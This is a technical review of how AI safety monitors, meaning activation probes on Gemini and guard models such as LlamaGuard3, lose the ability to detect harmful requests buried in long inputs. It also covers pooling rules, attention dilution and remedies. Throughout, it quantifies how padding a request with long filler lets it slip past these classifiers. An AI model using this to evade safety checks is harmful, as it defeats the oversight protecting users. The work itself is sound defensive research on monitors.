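Kramár and colleagues ran the most direct test in January 2026. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. For each probe design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and they built the attack prompts similarly.

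| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Rolling window with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Softmax in training, MultiMax in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Softmax attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

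The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for their further experiments, takes attention-weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest.

Two comparisons isolate the effect of pooling. The moving-average probe is trained the same way as the mean probe and differs only in how it combines scores at test time, but it missed 1.7% of the long attacks, while the mean probe missed 99.1%. Replacing softmax with MultiMax after training cut the misses from 87.9% to zero. Gemini's attention and position encoding were the same in every case, so pooling caused nearly all of these misses.

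The harmful request must therefore leave a clear trace in Gemini's activations even among 900,000 tokens. A request at the start of the prompt has the same activations as it would in a short prompt, because later tokens cannot affect it. But many requests came after some or all of the code, which could have altered their activations, and the probes that rely on the highest scores found nearly all of those too.

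The percentages imply 231 long attacks and 812 harmless long prompts. So MultiMax missed one attack and the rolling-window probe missed seven, a difference too small to rank them. The gaps between these probes and the mean or softmax probes are far too large to be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which doesn't match their results. Softmax attention flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. The MultiMax probes, by contrast, produced many false alarms.

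An automated search also led to max pooling. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, and started it from a softmax attention probe. The search tested about 2,500 designs. An early success was essentially MultiMax with learned weights for the heads, and the final design used both the highest and the lowest value over all tokens. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. However, the search used some long inputs to choose between designs, so this isn't a pure test of generalising from short text.

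Max pooling costs little on ordinary text. On a set of public classification tasks without a change in length, the softmax attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and a MultiMax version had 0.979. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.)

### What a separate threshold for long inputs would fix

Kramár and colleagues set all thresholds on short prompts, so some of these errors might disappear with a threshold tuned for long ones. They don't report error rates by threshold for long inputs, but they repeat the test in an appendix with stricter thresholds, which they obtained by giving missed attacks one-fifth of the original weight.

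| Pooling rule | Original threshold: missed | Original threshold: flagged | Stricter threshold: missed | Stricter threshold: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Softmax attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 0.9% | 23.4% |
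| Softmax in training, MultiMax in testing | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

"Missed" refers to long attacks and "flagged" to harmless long prompts. The researchers may have kept a different one of the 100 trained probes under each weighting, so the weighting may not explain all of the difference in results.

For the MultiMax probes, much of the problem comes from the threshold. In the last row, the stricter threshold cut false alarms from 44.0% to 3.8% but led to five missed attacks. This matches the simple model, in which the highest harmless score rises with length but the needle's score is still higher. The stricter threshold also raised that probe's misses on short attacks from 8% to 24%, so a developer would want to apply it only to long inputs.

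No threshold would make the mean-pooled probe useful on long prompts. At the original threshold, it flagged 0.5% of harmless long prompts and 0.9% of long attacks, so it barely distinguished them. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, their averages are about 0.2 standard deviations apart, and catching 90% of the long attacks would mean flagging about 86% of harmless long prompts. This estimate is rough because the probe flagged only two attacks, but even a separation several times as large would be little use.

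Softmax attention falls between the two. It flagged 28 of the 231 long attacks and none of the 812 harmless prompts, so its scores still partly separate attacks from harmless prompts. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless long prompts would probably catch at least 45% of the attacks, up from 12%. The probe would still perform far worse than the rolling-window one.

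### Teaching softmax to find the needle

The softmax probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Softmax pooling can therefore find a request among a million tokens. The ordinary softmax probe failed because its short training texts never required it to do this. The two percentages don't match whole numbers of prompts out of 231 and 812, so the researchers may have tested this probe on a somewhat different set.

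Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-window probe achieves similar error rates on long inputs after training on short text.

Training on long inputs doesn't guarantee success either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe that pooled tokens with one attention head did consistently worse than a similar probe that averaged them, especially on long chatbot responses. The paper suggests that when one class is rare in the training data, training does little to make the pooling rule attend to the tokens that reveal it. Weighting both classes equally helped substantially but did not close the gap on long responses.

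With a lot of data, the choice of pooling rule matters less. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 2.1 billion tokens of recorded AI agent sessions, some as long as 221,000 tokens. A language model had divided the sessions into chunks and labelled over a million chunks as harmful or harmless. Every probe scored each token, and a session was flagged if any chunk crossed the threshold, so the final step was always a maximum. The probes differed in how they used earlier tokens to compute each score.

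| How the probe uses earlier tokens | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 92.7% | 5.3% | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Softmax attention over all of them | 93.0% | 6.0% | 88.4% | 16.7% |
| Recurrent memory | 94.1% | 5.4% | 93.1% | 10.8% |

The recurrent probe updates a small memory at every token and can learn what to discard. It located the harmful chunks clearly better than the other two probes, but all three were close at classifying whole sessions. The softmax probe's false alarms on harmless chunks may come from its running average, which can stay high long after the harmful part has passed.

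Alfano and colleagues also ran the probes on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest with 1.02 million tokens. With the same thresholds, the recurrent probe flagged 0.6% of them, the probe without memory 0.7% and the softmax probe 1.6%. A probe that takes the maximum over a very long text can evidently keep false alarms low if developers train it and set its threshold on long texts. However, most sessions were much shorter than a million tokens, and ordinary coding is probably easier to recognise as harmless than security work.

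The probes could detect harmful sessions without being trained on labels that showed where the harm was. The researchers trained matched pairs of recurrent probes, one with a label for each chunk and one with a single label per session. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes trained on session labels were slightly better at detecting harmful sessions (0.958 against 0.947 in one pair) but far worse at detecting harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900). Carbonneau and colleagues had noted the same pattern in multiple-instance learning, where the best classifier of bags, or groups of instances, is rarely the best classifier of individual instances.

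### When the evidence is in many tokens

On short texts, the ranking of the pooling rules changes from task to task. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical advice. Softmax, attention and mean pooling did best. The two rules based on a maximum came close to those three on only one of the datasets, and the last token did consistently poorly. The researchers' explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens rather than on a few.

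*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking in texts of at most 512 tokens. The last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, against 0.885 for max pooling and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Averaging over only the response gave 0.932, which means that including the prompt caused much of the mean's shortfall. Irrelevant tokens can therefore harm an average even in short texts.

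Last-token pooling relies on the underlying model's attention to collect evidence, and the result depends on what the last token is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues controlled this by adding a question at the end, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and probing the last token of the question. This probe did about as well as their moving-average probe. The performance of both fell between that of dedicated classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the chatbot itself. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6% as much. The moving-average and mean probes had the same training, so the difference between them again came from pooling at test time. A last-token probe is vulnerable to the same dispersion and position failures as a guard model.

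Relying on a few high scores has its own problem, even at moderate lengths. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes trained this way raised false alarms when harmless scientific conversations contained sensitive terms. Their remedy averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the $K$ highest windows:

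$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_K} \bar{s}_t, \qquad \bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=t-15}^{t} s_j$$

$T_K$ is the set of the $K = 8$ highest-scoring windows. Training also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught 36% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes. The conversations about chemical, biological and similar weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens.

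This rule should suit a short needle because the windows overlap. The eight that best cover a 20-token request would average 97% needle tokens, however long the text is. The overlap also puts a single high-scoring token in 16 windows, so averaging the top eight suppresses it no more than using one window would. The improvement probably comes largely from training with the rule and the added penalty. He and colleagues did not test inputs anywhere near as long as the Gemini prompts, which would contain hundreds of times as many harmless windows.

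### Prompted models on the same prompts

Kramár and colleagues gave the same test to three prompted Gemini models, which have no separate pooling formula.

| Prompted model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

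Flash and Pro missed long attacks at no higher a rate than short ones. The small improvement means little because the long prompts used different harmful requests, which may have been easier, but a loss as large as LongGuard's would still have been visible. A strong model can evidently find a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens despite dispersion, at least when the instruction specifies what to look for. Flash-Lite, a cheaper model in the same family, missed long attacks at almost five times the rate of short ones.

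The prompted models cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probes. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to Flash avoids most of that cost. With about 8% of inputs going to Flash, this combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap. Flash can only catch a long attack if the probe scores it high enough to count as uncertain, so a probe that averages across tokens would dismiss many long attacks before Flash received them.

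## What changes inside a guard model when the needle is diluted

Activation probes lose rare signals mainly because they use an explicit averaging formula, and a different formula can recover those signals. A guard model has no such formula to replace because its averaging happens inside attention. Chen and colleagues therefore looked inside six of their guards (LlamaGuard3, NemotronGuardV2, NemotronGuardV3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard). They traced unsafe needles through three steps: the decision token's attention to the needle, the margin between "unsafe" and "safe", and the verdict.

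### From attention to verdict

For each input, the researchers summed the decision token's attention weights in every head over three groups of tokens: the needle, the filler, and everything else, which is mostly the guard's own instructions and chat-format markers. They then averaged these sums over all heads and layers.

As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the needle fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. Attention to the filler rose steadily, while attention to the instructions and markers fell only slightly in most guards. The margins moved towards "safe" in all six guards, and in several, much of the distribution crossed zero, where the verdict changes.

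When copies of the needle filled the input instead, needle attention was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margins mostly held steady or rose slightly. Chen and colleagues describe this as no dilution and no drop in recall. But mean recall across all 13 models fell in that control, perhaps because of guards outside the six or because of unreadable verdicts, which the margin does not measure.

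### Why needle attention falls so slowly

If every token had the same logit, needle attention would fall 128-fold as the input grew 128-fold, so a fall of three to five times needs explaining. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derive a formula for the attention that one passage receives among others. With the needle's own length included, it becomes

$$A = \frac{k}{k + n e^{-g} + c e^{-h}}$$

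Here $k$ is the number of needle tokens, $n$ is the number of filler tokens, whose logits are $g$ lower than the needle's, and $c$ is the number of other tokens, whose logits are $h$ lower than the needle's. Needle attention falls in proportion to $1/n$ only once the filler term dominates the denominator. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, found a curve of this shape in tiny one-layer models with RoPE, where the reciprocal of the target's weight grew roughly linearly with length.

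A head that starts with nearly all of its attention on the needle therefore loses a much smaller fraction of that attention than a head that starts with only a little. The table does not account for the other tokens.

| Needle attention in a short input | With 128 times as much filler | Factor of decline |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 28% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 6.6% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 65 |
| 10% | 0.09% | 115 |

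Needle attention declines slowly across many heads, so a few heads of the first kind can't fully explain why the average falls slowly. In LlamaGuard3, the 5% of heads with the most needle attention accounted for 33.5% of the total at 256 words and 33.7% at 32,768. If needle attention in the other heads had fallen 128-fold, the top 5% would have ended up with more than 90% of the total.

Attention sinks are another candidate. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models attend to the first token because doing so keeps them from mixing information too much. A strong sink makes the last term of the denominator large, so filler changes little at first. But within any one head, if the logits are fixed, filler reduces attention to the sink and to the needle by the same factor. In the guards, attention to tokens outside the needle and filler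 fell only slightly, so most of the sink attention must be in heads that attend little to the needle.

Position probably matters too. Many heads attend mainly to nearby text, so distant filler adds little to their denominators, and these heads can still attend to a needle at the end of the input. If needles at the end kept all their attention and needles at the other four positions lost all of theirs, the average would fall exactly fivefold, assuming the five positions were equally common and started with equal attention. Needles may also be longer on average in longer inputs, since a 300-word response doesn't fit into 256 words. Logits can also change, because queries and keys in later layers depend on what earlier layers compute. Averages over all heads and positions can't show which of these matters most.

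### Correlations over 48 pairs

Chen and colleagues calculated mean needle attention, mean margin and recall for each of six guards at eight input lengths, then correlated the three measures across the 48 model-length pairs.

| Measures | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Needle attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Needle attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

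The last column controls for input length. Pairs with more needle attention still tend to have higher margins and recall, so the link isn't just a result of all three declining as inputs grow. Also controlling for the margin reduces the correlation between attention and recall to about 0.05, as expected if attention affects the verdict only through the margin. This drop is less informative than it seems, because a guard's verdict is essentially the sign of its margin.

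These results don't prove that lost attention causes the misses. The correlations control for length but not for differences between the guards, which track model family. At 32,768 words, the top heads of the three guards built on Qwen models gave the needle 11–15% of their attention, and those guards caught 32–50% of unsafe inputs. The top heads of the three built on Llama gave it 3–9%, and those guards caught 14–25%. Another difference between the two families could produce the same pattern. The 48 pairs are also far from independent, because each guard contributed eight, so the reported p-values (all below 0.0001) overstate the certainty.

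Causation could also run the other way, with later heads attending more to a passage because early layers have already detected that it is harmful. Within the Llama family, more attention did not mean better detection. LlamaGuard3's top heads gave the needle more than twice as much attention as NemotronGuardV2's (9.4% against 3.9%), but LlamaGuard3 caught fewer unsafe inputs (14.5% against 25.1%).

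Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured attention and errors for each trial rather than on average. Five small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, had to return a code number for a named item. Across 126,473 trials, attention on the relevant statement explained 35–58% of the variance in the loss within each model, while the logarithm of length explained 2–8%. Neutral filler did almost no harm in most of the models, and in one this was true for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different number for the same item. In texts without these conflicting statements, attention explained only 2–10% of the variance.

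LongGuard's Wikipedia filler contains no competing text of that kind, so this evidence supports the dilution account only fairly weakly. The question in Liu's task also names the item to look for, which helps the statement about that item get a high logit. A guard is given no such cue. In one model, Liu found that the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. With a threshold like this, a guard could lose most of its recall even if needle attention declined only three- to fivefold.

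### Heads that pick out the needle

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the term "retrieval head" for heads that copy from the input. They asked models to repeat a planted sentence and counted how often each head gave its highest attention weight to the token the model was writing. Fewer than about 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the tokens. When the researchers switched off the 50 or so heads that did it most often, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the task fell below 50. Switching off random heads did much less damage.

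A guard doesn't copy the needle, so it needs a different criterion. *DySCO* (2026) uses heads chosen by how much attention they send from a question to the relevant text. Chen and colleagues use something similar, a ratio of attention per token:

$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{needle}} / |\text{needle}|}{A_{\text{filler}} / |\text{filler}|}$$

For example, a head that gives 10% of its attention to a 20-token needle and 50% to 32,748 filler tokens has a $\sigma$ of about 330. A head that attends equally to all tokens has a $\sigma$ of 1. The researchers ranked the heads by $\sigma$ at each of the eight lengths, averaged the ranks and selected the top 5%. Most of these heads are 40–70% of the way through the network. Their $\sigma$ stayed far above 1 at every length, as expected, since extra filler doesn't change the ratio of two softmax weights.

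The researchers then ran the same inputs through the language models the guards were built on. The table compares each guard with its base model at 32,768 words.

| Guard | Needle attention in the base model's top heads | Needle attention in the guard's top heads | Correlation of head rankings | Overlap of top heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.96 | 0.47 |
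| NemotronGuardV3 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| PolyGuard | 5.7% | 14.7% | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 3.6% | 10.9% | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 3.1% | 13.6% | 0.79 | 0.09 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened existing heads rather than moving attention to different ones. The rankings over all heads support this, but the last column complicates it. That column shows the overlap between the base model's top heads and the guard's, calculated as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. YuFeng-XGuard's overlap is 0.09, so only about one in six of its top heads was also a top head in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the broad pattern but changed which heads rank highest, in some guards quite heavily.

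### Hiding the filler

Interventions give better evidence about causes than correlations do. Chen and colleagues ran two interventions on unsafe inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words and averaged the results over the six guards. In one, they hid part of the input from attention.

| What the guard can attend to, besides its instructions | Inputs flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 47.8% |
| The needle only | 70.2% |
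| An equal amount of random filler, without the needle | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points, so the guards could detect many of the needles they had missed. The last row rules out that guards flag more whenever they are given less text, but it shows little else, since any working classifier should flag less once the harmful passage is gone.

The 24% is surprisingly high, though, because a set of guards had classified the filler as harmless. Fragments of an article may look odd enough to cause false alarms. If the guards flag 24% without any evidence, the needle adds 24 points when the whole text is visible and 46 points when it is alone. By that measure, filler removes about half of the needle's effect.

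The 47.8% baseline is also hard to reconcile with the main benchmark, where recall for the same six guards averaged 39.8% at 16,384 words and 28.8% at 32,768. An average of 47.8% over the three lengths would require recall of about 75% at 8,192 words, but recall had already fallen to 53% at 4,096. The interventions may have used a subset of the inputs, or taken the verdict from the margin instead of the written answer, which would avoid unreadable outputs. Comparisons between the two sets of results are therefore rough.

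With that caveat, hiding the filler didn't fully restore recall. The six guards caught 78.6% of unsafe inputs at 256 words, about 8 points more than with the needle alone. The results in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) would predict such a shortfall. The researchers hid all irrelevant tokens from language models but kept the distance between the evidence and the question, and performance still fell as that distance grew.

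Liu disputes that this measures how much length reduces accuracy. In the retrieval task, hiding the filler lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Models are never trained on long empty gaps. On multiple-choice questions, such gaps lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, PolyGuard's base model, by 11 to 18 points. If Chen and colleagues also kept the original token positions, the gap alone could explain the missing 8 points, and hiding the filler would understate how much the filler reduces accuracy.

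### Amplifying needle attention

In the other intervention, the whole text stayed visible. The researchers multiplied the decision token's attention to the needle by 2, 4 or 8 in the selected 5% of heads, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

At the strongest setting, rescaling changes a weight of $w$ to $8w/(1+7w)$. Applying this formula to the averages in the table above raises needle attention in the top heads from 9% to 45% in LlamaGuard3, and from 3% to 21% in NemotronGuardV3. Across the six guards, needle attention rises by a factor of four to six and a half, which roughly reverses the drop caused by dilution. Yet rescaling recovered only 6.4 points, a bit under 30% of what hiding the filler recovered.

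That share may understate the effect of dilution. The change affected only the decision token's own attention, so it did not help when information about the harm reaches this token indirectly, through tokens after the needle. It also left the heads outside the top 5% unchanged, and these hold roughly half to three-quarters of all needle attention. Recall was still rising at the strongest setting.

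Some of the selected heads may be the wrong ones, because attention shows where a head reads but not what it passes on. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in models that had to find one image among several. They ranked heads by attention to the right image and, separately, by whether their output identified it. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 on both lists, and the models relied on these most.

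The share could also be too high, because extra attention to the needle might raise recall even where dilution didn't cause the miss. Chen and colleagues amplified only unsafe needles, so the same change might also make a guard flag harmless ones.

The comparison with random heads is weaker evidence than it appears, because those heads give the needle little attention to amplify. A head that gives the needle 0.1% of its attention gives it 0.8% after the change. Other studies have used stricter designs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) selected heads on one set of inputs, tested them on another, and drew its random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) also matched the layers, and switched heads off to test whether the model depended on them. Switching off heads identified at 8,000 tokens cut text retrieval at more than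 100,000 tokens to 9.1%. Nobody has switched off the selected heads in the guard models, so it is unclear how much the guards depend on them, even in short texts.

So the selected heads contribute to detection, but restoring their attention to the needle repairs only a small part of the loss. The rest could come from attention elsewhere in the network or from something other than attention.

### Training on short texts

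The comparison with base models is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that fine-tuning on short texts made guard models miss distant passages.

Training on short texts may be the reason dilution does so much harm, which would make the two explanations compatible. In short training texts, attention to the needle is always fairly high, so training never rewards a guard for answering "unsafe" when that attention is low. The attention probe on Gemini, which caught long attacks only after training on long inputs, is a simple example. Fine-tuning the same guard on long inputs would test this explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune any guards.

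Guards might also have learned to treat length itself as a sign of safety. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* how easily a classifier picks up such cues. Their probes detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in text read by an AI agent. On the standard test, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and nothing from the model. But if guards relied heavily on length, their margins should also have fallen when copies of the needle filled the input, and they mostly didn't.

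### Hidden states that drift with length

Another possibility is that long inputs move the last token's vector into a region where the classifier's learned boundary no longer applies. Ronchetti examined this in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (November 2026). kNNGuard needs no training. It stores the last-token vectors of 50 harmless and 50 harmful example prompts, finds the 13 closest to a new prompt, and takes a vote in which closer examples count for more. It does this in nine layers of a language model and combines the results.

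kNNGuard's standard examples have at most 256 tokens. On a content-safety dataset, its AUROC, averaged over two models with about 4 billion parameters each, fell from 0.742 for prompts of that length to 0.554, close to guessing, for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. When Ronchetti compared long prompts with long examples instead, the AUROC recovered to 0.722. Scoring the vector at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828.

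Harm was about equally detectable in the first, middle and last 256-token pieces of the long prompts, so there was little for filler to dilute, and this was not a needle test. The loss must have some other cause, plausibly a mismatch between long prompts and short examples.

The mismatch may be partly one of subject or style. kNNGuard's second branch uses a small text encoder to compare prompts, and the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens of each, so length can't affect it much. But long examples raised this branch's AUROC too, from 0.785 to 0.894, apparently because they resemble long prompts in content as well as in length.

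The direct measurements of drift have a similar problem. They come from a dataset for detecting false answers, where Ronchetti compared the average vector of the short examples with that of new prompts. In one model, the cosine similarity was 0.84 for short prompts, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.26 for long ones. If length alone caused the drift, the long prompts should have the lowest similarity. The short examples all came from one source within the dataset, so the medium and long prompts may also differ from them in other ways.

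Drift probably matters less for a trained guard than for a method that relies on 100 stored examples. When copies of the needle filled equally long inputs of 32,768 words, the guards' margins showed no general shift towards "safe". This doesn't rule out drift, because thousands of copies might overpower a moderate amount of it.

### A threshold that no longer fits

A lower threshold for long inputs could recover some of the loss. The margins that Chen and colleagues report can't show how much, because they cover only unsafe needles. For the four guards that almost always gave a readable verdict, the error rates in the main benchmark allow an estimate of what recall would be at 32,768 words if each guard had the same false positive rate as at 256 words. The estimate assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread.

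| Guard | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Estimated recall at 32,768 words with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 66% | 15% | 36% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 50% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% | 33% | 59% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83% | 32% | 46% |

On average, a new threshold would recover 18 of the 50 points lost. The rest of the loss occurs because the model separates safe and unsafe inputs less well. The exact figures depend on the assumption, but a poorly fitting threshold clearly explains part of the decline, and probably less than half.

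### Doubt about mostly harmless documents

A guard might also detect the needle and still output "safe". One harmful request in 25,000 words of encyclopaedia text could look like quoted material, and guards train on examples where the label usually describes the whole text. The benchmark counts these outputs as misses.

The interventions can't distinguish dilution from uncertainty about whether the needle is a real request. Hiding the filler restores attention to the needle, but it also turns a mostly harmless document into a plainly harmful request. The effect of position is compatible with this uncertainty, since a request in the middle of an article looks like part of the article.

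Doubt alone would not obviously reduce attention to the needle, so it is unlikely to fully replace dilution as an explanation. It could still explain why amplifying that attention helped so little. The prompted Gemini models that found attacks in long code had instructions about what to look for, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which is given a written policy, lost the least recall of all the guards. Both results fit the idea that clear instructions reduce doubt, although these models also differ from the others in many ways.

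One could test for doubt directly by telling the guard that a single harmful passage makes the whole text unsafe, then asking it to quote the worst passage before giving its verdict. If it quotes the needle and then answers "safe", it has found the passage but misclassified the document. If it quotes harmless filler, it has probably missed the needle.

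## Sharper and sparser attention

Changing how logits are turned into weights might restore the attention that the needle loses to filler. Some methods sharpen softmax by multiplying the logits, which moves weight towards the highest-scoring tokens. Others replace softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic tasks and language modelling, but Chen and colleagues also tried sharpening on six guard models.

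### Adaptive temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature $\theta$ below 1 sharpens attention. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the top token gets all the weight at any length, which lowers accuracy whenever the wrong token is on top. Veličković and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive temperature, which sets $\theta$ according to the entropy $H$ of the attention weights. They generated inputs on which their trained head did not give the correct item the highest logit, found the temperature that gave this item the most weight, and fitted a curve:

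$$\frac{1}{\theta} \approx -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4$$

The method never raises the temperature above 1. The curve sharpens attention most when the entropy $H$ is about 4, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 55 tokens, where the temperature $\theta$ is about 0.4. Above an entropy of about 6, or about 400 tokens, the curve no longer gives a temperature between 0 and 1, so this version stops helping in the heads whose attention is most dispersed. In the small HoPE model with full attention, mean entropy had already passed 7 at 64K tokens.

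The gain was never more than four points on the task of finding the highest-priority item. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out 30 algorithms, such as sorting, written out as text. Using adaptive temperature only after training didn't work well, because a number in these texts often spans several tokens and the curve pushes attention towards a single token. A guard would face the same difficulty with a needle of 20 tokens. Using adaptive temperature during fine-tuning as well improved results on nearly all 30 algorithms.

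Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say that it doesn't escape their dispersion proof.

### Scaling logits with length

To escape the proof while keeping softmax, the temperature has to keep falling as the input grows. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies each logit $e_i$ by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and each head learns its own $s$. The weight of token $i$ becomes

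$$p_i = \frac{n^{s e_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} n^{s e_j}}$$

For one needle token with a gap $g$ over equal filler logits, this gives

$$p = \frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg} + n - 1}$$

The needle's weight tends to 1 if $g$ is larger than $1/s$, because the numerator then outgrows the number of filler tokens, and to 0 if $g$ is smaller. When the filler logits are unequal, the needle's weight still tends to 1 if its logit exceeds the highest filler logit by more than $1/s$.

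Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment. A model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each input length up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed $a \ln n + b$. Nakanishi then trained models with and without Scalable-Softmax at that length and tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The model with Scalable-Softmax did so fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed on all but short texts.

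Dispersion may not explain all of that difference. Before the test, Nakanishi raised RoPE's base 50-fold without further training, which hurt the ordinary model even on short texts. But *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that Scalable-Softmax improved performance beyond the training length with almost every position encoding tested, including RoPE. The choice of encoding still mattered, so sharper attention doesn't replace a position encoding that works at long range.

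Existing guards were trained with softmax, which limits what they could gain from replacing it now. When Nakanishi switched a model to Scalable-Softmax after pretraining, retrieval improved substantially but stayed well below that of the model trained with it from the start. Switching for the last eighth of pretraining was only slightly better than switching afterward.

#### Why a logarithm, and which power of it

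*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind LongGuard) gives a theoretical argument for $\ln n$. In its simplest model, queries, keys and values are the token vectors scaled to length one, and any two different tokens have the same cosine similarity $\rho$. A token's logit is then 1 for itself and $\rho$ for every other token, before the multiplier $s \ln n$.

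In the limit of long inputs, attention changes abruptly at $s = 1/(1-\rho)$. Below this threshold, attention becomes uniform, and without residual connections a single layer turns all tokens into nearly the same vector. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so no information moves between tokens. For $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is $s = 2$. After one layer, the similarity between tokens tends to 1 below the threshold and stays at 0.5 above it. This threshold matches the condition for Scalable-Softmax, with a gap of $1-\rho$. Chen, Lin and colleagues prove a similar result when the similarities vary within a fixed range.

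They say the result also supports YaRN, although they list YaRN's multiplier as growing with $(\ln n)^2$, which would eventually be too much in their model. Other theorists treated logits as random draws from a normal distribution and arrived at $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose logit is within $t$ of the highest one, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier is then

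$$\Lambda = \max_{t > 0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

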